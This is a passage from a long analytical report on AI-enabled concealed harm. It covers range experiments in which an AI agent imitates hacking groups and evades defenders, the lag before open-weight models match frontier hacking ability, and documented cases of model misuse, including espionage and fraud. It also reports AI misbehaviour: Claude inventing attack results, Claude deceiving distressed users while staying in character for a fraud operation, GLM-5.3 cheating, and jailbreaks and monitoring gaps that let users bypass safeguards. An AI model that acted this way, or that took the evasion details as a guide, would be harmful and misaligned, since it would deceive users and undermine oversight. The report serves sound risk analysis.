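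| APT44 | 49 min | 2 h | 10 min | No figure |
| Lazarus | Never | Never | 14 min | No figure |

The median detection time was 30 minutes across the 13 runs that had one. The defender never noticed the attack in four runs, although the paper's text mentions only three.

Three of the four undetected attacks were on the company network, where the attacker took over eight, 10 and 11 machines. These runs come closest to concealed harm of any in the experiments, because the attacker succeeded without the defender knowing. Three out of 10 is a very uncertain estimate, however, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% even if the runs were a random sample of attacks.

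On the company network, every defender that noticed the attacker did so within about two hours. The other three did not notice it in the remaining three hours or so. Detection seems to have depended more on whether a defender was looking in the right place than on a small, constant risk at every step. An average *q* would hide that difference between defenders.

Early detection did not protect the defenders here either. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but the attacker still went on to take over all 12 machines it could reach, including the defender's own. The runs lasted only a few hours, so they can't show whether an AI agent could stay hidden for months, as long-term espionage requires.

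### Why imitation weakens attribution

Investigators identify hacking groups partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they work. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists each group's known techniques. Balassone and colleagues compared their agents' actions on the company network with this catalogue. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they observed appeared in the profile of the group the agents were imitating. The match was closest for APT29 and weakest for Lazarus.

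This matters even when the victim sees the whole attack. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain group is responsible, then finds a pattern of habits that appears in 80% of that group's operations but only 4% of everyone else's. The pattern is 20 times as likely if the group is guilty, so the investigator can be about 95% confident that it is.

If one in 10 of the other attackers uses AI to reproduce the group's pattern as reliably as the group does, the pattern appears in 11.6% of other attackers' operations, and the investigator's confidence falls to 87%. If half of them do so, it falls to 66%. The imitation weakens the evidence of who carried out the attack without removing any evidence of what happened.

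Imitation would also help groups that never try it, because a government whose hackers did carry out an attack could more credibly claim that someone had copied them. Even moderate doubt could prevent sanctions or indictments.

In all 20 runs of the experiment, the agents began in the same way, whichever group they were imitating, and differences appeared only in attacks that got further. If many real attackers used the same few models, the early stages of their attacks might look alike without anyone intending it, which would be a second problem for investigators.

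An agent can match a hacking group's profile and still fail to fool an investigator. Hacking groups share many habits, so an agent imitating APT28 might match APT29's profile nearly as well. The agents also used at most 34% of the techniques that were both in a group's profile and possible on the ranges, and none used the concealment methods that several of these groups are known for. Balassone and colleagues argue that the agents could plausibly pass for the real groups, but they also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". A more direct test would be to give experienced analysts the records of these attacks, mixed with records of real ones, and ask them who was responsible for each.

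Analysts would normally have other evidence too, including payments, rented servers, informants and any records held by the company that served the model, and imitating a group's habits changes none of it. The paper's results support giving less weight than before to evidence from tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which is a milder conclusion than "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution" in its subtitle.

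The study also involved companies with a commercial interest in its results. Alias Robotics built the software that ran the agents, and one author works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes ranges of this kind as "the only viable mechanism" for keeping defensive AI up to date. A company in this position benefits if AI attackers look formidable and AI defenders look necessary.

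Some of the results are awkward for the company, which makes them easier to believe. Its own model lost an average of 9.8 machines on the company network, about twice as many as Opus 4.6. The researchers also concluded that the design of the network mattered more than which AI defended it.

The small sample is a more serious weakness than the commercial interest. Each combination of group, network and defender had a single run, and every run used the same attacking model, Opus 4.6. Its 10 wins on the company network show that it could reliably break into that network, but don't establish that it could break into any other company's. The model is also out of date. It averaged 16 of the 32 steps on the range The Last Ones, fewer than Mythos Preview, and AISI has since seen two models solve a much harder range.

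### Will AI attackers stay noisy?

Investigators' findings from real attacks broadly agree with these experiments. When the NCSC described the rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it said current agent tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect. According to Martin, it also warned that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth".

The NCSC's view is limited because the agency learns about attacks mainly when somebody notices them. Even if a third of AI-run intrusions went undetected, the ones organisations reported would still look easy to detect.

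The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects detection to become much harder. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, describes a "coming detection gap" between attacks by AI agents and traditional ones. The NCSC was describing the tools in use now, so the two views are compatible, though they may differ on whether AI attacks will stay noisy.

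AI attackers could remain noisy for a while. Opus 4.6 was noisy even when told not to be, and OpenAI's models improved greatly at attacking while their evasion scores stayed flat. But models may be noisy only because nobody has trained them to be quiet. Dawson and Wood suggest that training rewards an agent for completing the task and rarely penalises the traces it leaves, though they did not test this. If they are right, the noise could disappear quickly once a developer or an attacker had a reason to remove it. Current evidence supports the NCSC's description of today's tools but is a weak basis for predicting those of 2028.

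Repeated range tests would help settle the question. Researchers could keep the network and the defenders the same, tell each new model to stay hidden, and count the attacks that succeed unnoticed. They would need roughly 90 runs of each model to distinguish one that goes unnoticed 30% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost $50. At that price, the computing for 90 runs would cost about $4,500 per model, so cost is not much of an obstacle. A rising share of unnoticed successes would support the IAPS view.

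Decoy systems, known as honeypots, could show what real attackers choose to do, which tests on ranges can't. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose building honeypots that attract AI agents and record their behaviour. Because a honeypot has no legitimate users, its owner can treat almost any visitor as suspect, including one that ordinary security software would miss. Researchers could then measure what share of AI intruders that software detects, and whether the share is falling.

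Companies that serve models could provide another measure of how often attacks go unnoticed. Kraprayoon and colleagues also want a standard way for these companies to report attacks, and an exchange where they and cloud providers would share findings. Suppose the companies identified 100 successful intrusions from their own records and then contacted the victims. If 90 victims already knew, AI attackers would still be easy to detect, but if only 30 did, many attacks would be going unnoticed. This method would miss attackers who run private copies of open-weight models, who are also the most free to retrain a model for stealth.

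## How far behind the leading models are those anyone can get?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For hacking, the lag is usually close to seven months. Anyone who wants to run a frontier capability on their own machines, with no company watching, generally has to wait about that long. This wait, the access lag, is the time between a frontier model first showing a capability and a non-frontier actor being able to use it without supervision.

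### Measuring the lag

The usual method finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open-weight one, then subtracts the release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = *D* − *T*,

where *D* is the open-weight model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model reached its score. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model in June, scored 60. The lag shows how old an open-weight model's level of ability is, not how much better the best closed model has become.

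A small difference in score can change the lag by months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. It came out on 20 April 2026, 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, and 256 days after GPT-5, which scored 150.0. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5 rather than Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would have been more than eight months instead of five. Epoch's error range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so the lag of any single model is a rough figure.

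Lag estimates averaged over several models are steadier than those based on one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, its newest general estimate. The May estimate also put open-weight models 8 points behind on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly the same amount, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so a model 8 points behind GPT-5.5 would be more than eight months behind, about twice the average lag Epoch lists. The average seems to depend heavily on how Epoch matches models, and four months may be too short.

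The latest estimate is shorter still. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

### AISI's study of hacking ability

The gap between open-weight and leading models in general ability is only a rough guide to the gap in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models.

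The first test used 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. AISI grades the tasks by how much security experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

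GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. Their results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, so the similarity isn't due to easy tasks alone. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI's headline figure is 4 to 7 months.

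AISI previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The new figure is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research found, according to The Decoder.

AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The distinction matters little for espionage because an intruder needs both abilities. A forecast of long operations should therefore use a lag closer to seven months than four.

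The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, for an attempt at the 32-step attack. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with V4-Pro would cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. On narrow tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These prices are for hosted models, and a person running a private copy has to buy or rent the hardware.

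AISI warned against projecting its result forward. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and its study could not show how soon open-weight models would repeat them. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open-weight models had stayed five months behind that trend, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview.

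### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI tested it together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. On average, the US models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did so on none. The evaluators had turned off the US models' safeguards, so a member of the public would have got less help from those models.

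In the assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the best US models did so in six or seven.

The evaluators described K3 as significantly below the frontier, but it was only three to five months behind on this test. It completed an average of 17 steps, between the 16 of Opus 4.6, from February, and the 22 that Mythos Preview completed in AISI's first tests in April. The leading models had improved so much since February that even a short lag meant a large difference in ability.

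The one run K3 completed matters more for a forecast than its average. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. As in AISI's other tests, no defenders were present to notice the attack.

### GLM-5.3

Open-weight models improved again within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights two weeks later. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score.

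It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models of similar ability to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has warned about open-weight models' safeguards. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back 6-7 months from October, so open-weight models would match the leading models of March or April. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so by Epoch's estimate GLM-5.3 may have caught up with it or fallen just short.

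Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke instructions in separate tests. A model that ignores instructions may be poorly suited to causing concealed harm, because someone trying to stay hidden needs it to do only what they ask.

### Why the estimates disagree

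Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* drew on 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. It found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
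| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
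| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can train a model on a public test's questions or similar material, deliberately or not, because both circulate online. Attacking a real target's network is more like taking a private test, since nobody has trained the model on that network. The lag in real attacks may therefore be longer than the lag measured on public benchmarks.

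Researchers also define the lag in different ways. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached a given score. By this method, Kimi K2.5 reached one score about 10 months after the first closed model did, although K2.5 itself was less than 10 months behind the frontier. This definition suits forecasts of misuse, which depend on how long the public waits for a particular ability.

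Release dates can make the wait look shorter than it was. Developers have working models before they announce them, so a capability may exist for months before the count begins. The count can also end too early, because outsiders can't run a private copy until the weights are released. K3's weights were due 11 days after its launch, and GLM-5.3's came two weeks after the announcement.

Models also improve after their first release. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. Another group with enough money and skill could also have given GLM-5.2's public weights further training. A test on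 release day therefore shows only the minimum that people will eventually be able to do with a set of weights.

### Who can run the largest models

Downloading a model is easier than running it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at half a byte each would still take 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would require more than 40 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

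Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford the computers and experts. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, produced the framework together. An intelligence service or a large company could run K3 soon after its release. An individual could rent the hardware, but the supplier might keep payment records.

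People who want to run models on their own computers have to wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the leading models within a year. A forecast should therefore assume a lag of several months for a state and up to about a year for a person with one good computer.

### Other routes to the same capability

Someone can misuse a hosted model without waiting for open weights. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the model providers' systems flagged one request to GPT-5.2 and nine to Opus 4.5, and the hacker carried on. If monitoring catches so little, switching to a private copy of an open-weight model hardly reduces a wrongdoer's risk.

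Resold accounts offer similar access, and the NCSC has already found attackers using them. But the model's developer can still close such an account, so the user remains under some supervision. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine.

A developer can also use a technique called distillation, which means collecting many of a stronger model's answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. This shortens the lag because the developer doesn't have to discover everything again. However, the weaker model learns little about subjects the stronger one refuses to discuss. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results in attacking software. It could also help explain why open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on general ability, though none of the comparisons tests this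 directly.

Stealing a model's weights could reduce the lag to almost nothing, and a thief might even obtain a model before its developer released it. The thief would need the hardware to run the model and would have good reason to keep it secret, so the most likely thief is a state. Such a theft would never show up in comparisons of published models, so a forecast should allow for it separately.

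Falling training costs also spread capabilities, but more slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes how more efficient training lets more actors afford a given level of ability, while the richest developers can use the same improvements to go further and stay ahead.

Epoch AI's data fit the first effect. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. K2.5 used less than a third as much computing and scored 22 points higher. Distillation may have contributed, so better training methods may not explain the whole improvement.

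The leading models may also have taken less computing to train than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 17 times Epoch's estimate for K2.5, and a wealthy state or company that knows how to use the computing well could reach it. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with Pilz, Heim and Brown's second effect.

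### What could widen the gap

Moonshot has tried to make an open-weight model worse at hacking. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model got better at attacking software as training continued. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming work.

Moonshot then compared the public version with one trained with the hacking data included. Each had three attempts at turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks. The version with the hacking data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the public version on 81.0%, so the public version failed twice as often. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that it was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

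This result adds to mixed evidence about removing training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which removal greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and one in which it did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They expected hacking to be a difficult case because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, and Moonshot's small reduction fits that expectation.

Even a larger reduction would have little effect unless other developers made similar reductions. An attacker can choose whichever open-weight model is best for the job, so anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can use GLM-5.3 instead. The access lag therefore depends on the least cautious of the leading developers.

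Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to run safety tests with selected partners, which added two weeks to the lag. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

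Government controls could have a larger effect. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft was open for public comment. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the rules could keep future Chinese models out of foreign hands if officials treated a general-purpose model as such a tool and publishing its weights as an export. If the rules covered only specialised hacking products, the lag would hardly change. Neither version could remove weights that people have already downloaded.

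American oversight has focused on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some of them for hacking risks but does not yet cover open-weight models.

Companies can also restrict who uses their strongest models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software. This stops many people from taking the quickest route, which is to misuse a hosted model. It may also make distillation harder, because fewer outsiders can collect the models' answers. But it doesn't slow a developer who improves a model independently.

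### The case for open models

Restricting open-weight models would take away real benefits. AISI notes that users can adapt these models to particular tasks and need not worry that a supplier will change or withdraw them. Researchers can examine the model itself, which some safety research requires. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier to serve speakers of less common languages and spread influence over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims.

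Defenders also benefit from these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot says open-weight models can help organisations check old software that is seldom reviewed for security. A small hospital could afford many more of these checks at V4-Pro's prices than at Opus 4.5's.

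The Next Web also quotes Papadatos, who thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The disagreement is partly about speed, because attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day and whoever can act on it first has the advantage.

### Using the lag to prepare

The access lag gives defenders a chance to act before attackers have the same models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should use it to prepare, because trying to stop a capability from ever spreading would be unrealistic and require intrusive controls.

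Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after the programme began.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In a hypothetical example, if half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install it every two months, 25% are still exposed after four months and about 9% after seven. An access lag of four months would therefore leave attackers nearly three times as many targets as a lag of seven months.

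A repair can also help attackers if users receive it late. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These attacks depended on the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, which a longer access lag would not have shortened.

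By October 2026 defenders were under strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws that became known as "Black October". Lambert took emergency responders' heavy workload as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. Uren assumes that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and argues that governments should therefore now put less effort into restricting models and more into securing their own and private systems.

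Repairs help most against intrusions that depend on software flaws. They do little against fraud or covert propaganda, so preparing for those requires better ways to detect the harm and identify who is responsible.

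## Who has been caught misusing AI, and how were they caught?

Spies, extortionists, a lone activist, a dating-app business and an armed group have misused commercial AI models. In most well-documented cases, the company that provided the model noticed the misuse. Victims and an outside researcher revealed other cases. But the companies also wrote the most detailed accounts of misuse, and they can describe only what they found.

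### Espionage with Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

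The group had to hide from Anthropic as well as from its targets. Anthropic noticed the activity because it was so sustained, but did not say when it began, so it is unclear how long detection took. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts and warned affected organisations. The public learned of the campaign in November. Anthropic also found signs that the group had already given other teams its access to victims' networks, and banning the accounts could not shut those teams out.

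Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. People chose the targets, approved each move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, though it published them for several later cases. The percentage also depends on what one counts. A model that makes several requests a second will account for nearly all the actions in a campaign, even if a person makes every important decision.

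The estimate also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same group would have achieved without Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so a larger team of skilled people could probably have done the same work more slowly.

Claude also exaggerated its success. Passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check everything. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes this checking as one of the main practical barriers to fully automated attacks.

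Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers see the campaign, and it used the report to argue that Claude is crucial to cyber defence. It also admitted that Claude invented results, which is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

### Extortion using a victim's account

Criminals have used the same models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it.

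The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They reached systems at an airline that held records of tens of millions of passengers. They also broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they collected login data for more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

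They did not always pay for the AI. During one intrusion they stole an API key, a code that lets software use someone's paid account with a model provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from the key's rightful owner, who is also billed for them.

Anthropic detected and banned the affiliates' accounts but didn't say how long the whole operation had lasted. Victims who received a ransom demand knew about the theft by then, whether or not Anthropic had told them. One affiliate was careless about staying anonymous and exposed a server address and several access codes. The same affiliate also registered a web address imitating the French national police.

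### A lone activist and a dating-app business

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, entirely on stolen API keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a website where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The activist's goal was to publish the data, so in the end only the activist's identity had to stay hidden.

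In the largest fraud in the same collection, which needed no hacking, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps advertised real people and charged customers to keep talking, but about three-quarters of the profiles that customers saw were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person.

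The studio hid the fraud from its customers, from the app stores and from the companies whose models it used. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few conversations, including some with people who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

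This case supports forecasting mass fraud separately. The fraud needed a model that could hold a conversation, and a customer who became suspicious of one persona did not put the other 4,700 at risk.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The hacking program Artex appeared in July 2026, and the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Martin reports that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, identified Artex as the tool used against the European Commission, which had detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October. In mid-November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using Artex to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors.

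The victim noticed this attack. The attackers may have got in before the first signs appeared, so 22 October is only the latest possible date for the break-in.

The Commission took longer to discover the damage than to detect the attack. On 19 November its spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. Five days later, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, the Commission's online training site. This was 33 days after the first signs of the attack.

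This was the Commission's third disclosed cyber incident of 2026. The others, in January and March, happened before Artex was released, so attackers evidently did not need it to get into the Commission's systems. Officials have not linked the three incidents.

The wider warnings also came largely from victims. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about incidents. The agency named five programs similar to Artex and advised defenders not to focus on any one of them, because "different tools come and go".

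Together with Anthropic's cases, these attacks give a rough idea of how quickly a method spreads. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a state group running a mostly automated campaign. A lone activist was running one by the following spring, six to eight months later. Ten months after the first case, anyone could download Artex. The six-to-eight-month gap is close to the seven-month access lag for hacking, but the activist used a hosted model, so was not waiting for open weights. The know-how had to spread too. The first two dates record when someone noticed the campaigns, and other groups may have started earlier.

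### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, learned how the armed group Boko Haram used AI from 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports a former commander's account of training sessions in 2023 or 2024. The trainers, who probably belonged to the Islamic State network, taught dozens of members to use AI chatbots. The group used the chatbots to plan attacks, make bombs and do everyday work throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025.

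The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and reports that both of the group's factions had set up AI units. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the former members described using its chatbot, so all six companies could in principle have seen the requests.

Boko Haram wants people to know about its attacks, so they are not concealed harm, but it had to hide its preparations from the chatbot companies and the Nigerian security forces. Former members told Juelich that trained users could get past the chatbots' safeguards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She published her findings in July 2026, about a year after the latest use she recorded. Some companies may have banned accounts without saying so, but the group evidently kept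 access to at least some chatbots for a long time.

The interviews are better evidence that the group used AI than that AI made it more dangerous. In one case, a faction used AI to work out how its fighters could jump trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The former members described strong enthusiasm for AI, and some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional.

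Juelich (2026) expects more groups to follow, calling Boko Haram "just the start" in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts more modest effects, "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying mainly on commercial and open-source tools. Both predictions could be right, because many groups could adopt AI without any of them gaining a dramatic new ability.

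Individuals have used chatbots in attacks as well. The German broadcaster DW reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. Attackers write manifestos for others to read, so this case is weak evidence about concealment.

### Who noticed each case

The table includes one further case, a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, because the people using it no longer depend on a provider.

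| Who acted | Model | Harm hidden from | Who noticed | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked spies | Hosted | Provider and victims | Provider | Start unknown; ten days to establish the extent |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Hosted, partly on a stolen key | Provider; victims until the ransom demand | Provider; victims at the latest on receiving a demand | About three weeks on one key |
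| Lone activist | Hosted, on stolen keys | Provider and victims | Provider | One month |
| Dating-app studio | Hosted, through resellers | Customers, app stores and providers | Provider | Two weeks observed |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Hosted to build the system, private to run it | Courts and the people monitored | Provider, while the consultant was building it | Unknown |
| Attackers of the European Commission | Unknown | Victim | Victim | Start unknown; public told after four weeks |
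| Boko Haram | Hosted | Providers and security forces | Researcher | One to two and a half years |

The provider noticed five of the seven cases, but all five come from Anthropic's own reports. No provider is known to have noticed the other two. The table therefore can't show what share of misuse providers catch. Five in seven would be far too high an estimate if many cases like Boko Haram's remain unknown.

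Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, not as typical misuse. A forecaster can use them to show that a kind of harm has happened, but not to calculate how common it is.

In all five of Anthropic's cases, some harm had occurred before the company acted. For example, the spies had entered several networks, the extortionists had stolen data, and Mali's system was already in use. Providers did more to end operations, warn victims and supply evidence than to prevent the first harm. Those benefits are still large, particularly for attribution, because a provider may have records of the attacker's accounts and instructions, while the victim can see only the damage.

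### What a provider can see

The most obvious evidence is the text of the requests and the model's answers. Automated classifiers can search this text for signs of misuse, and a person can then investigate. Providers may also see which files and tools an agent uses, which is how Anthropic could describe much of what attackers stole as well as what they asked for.

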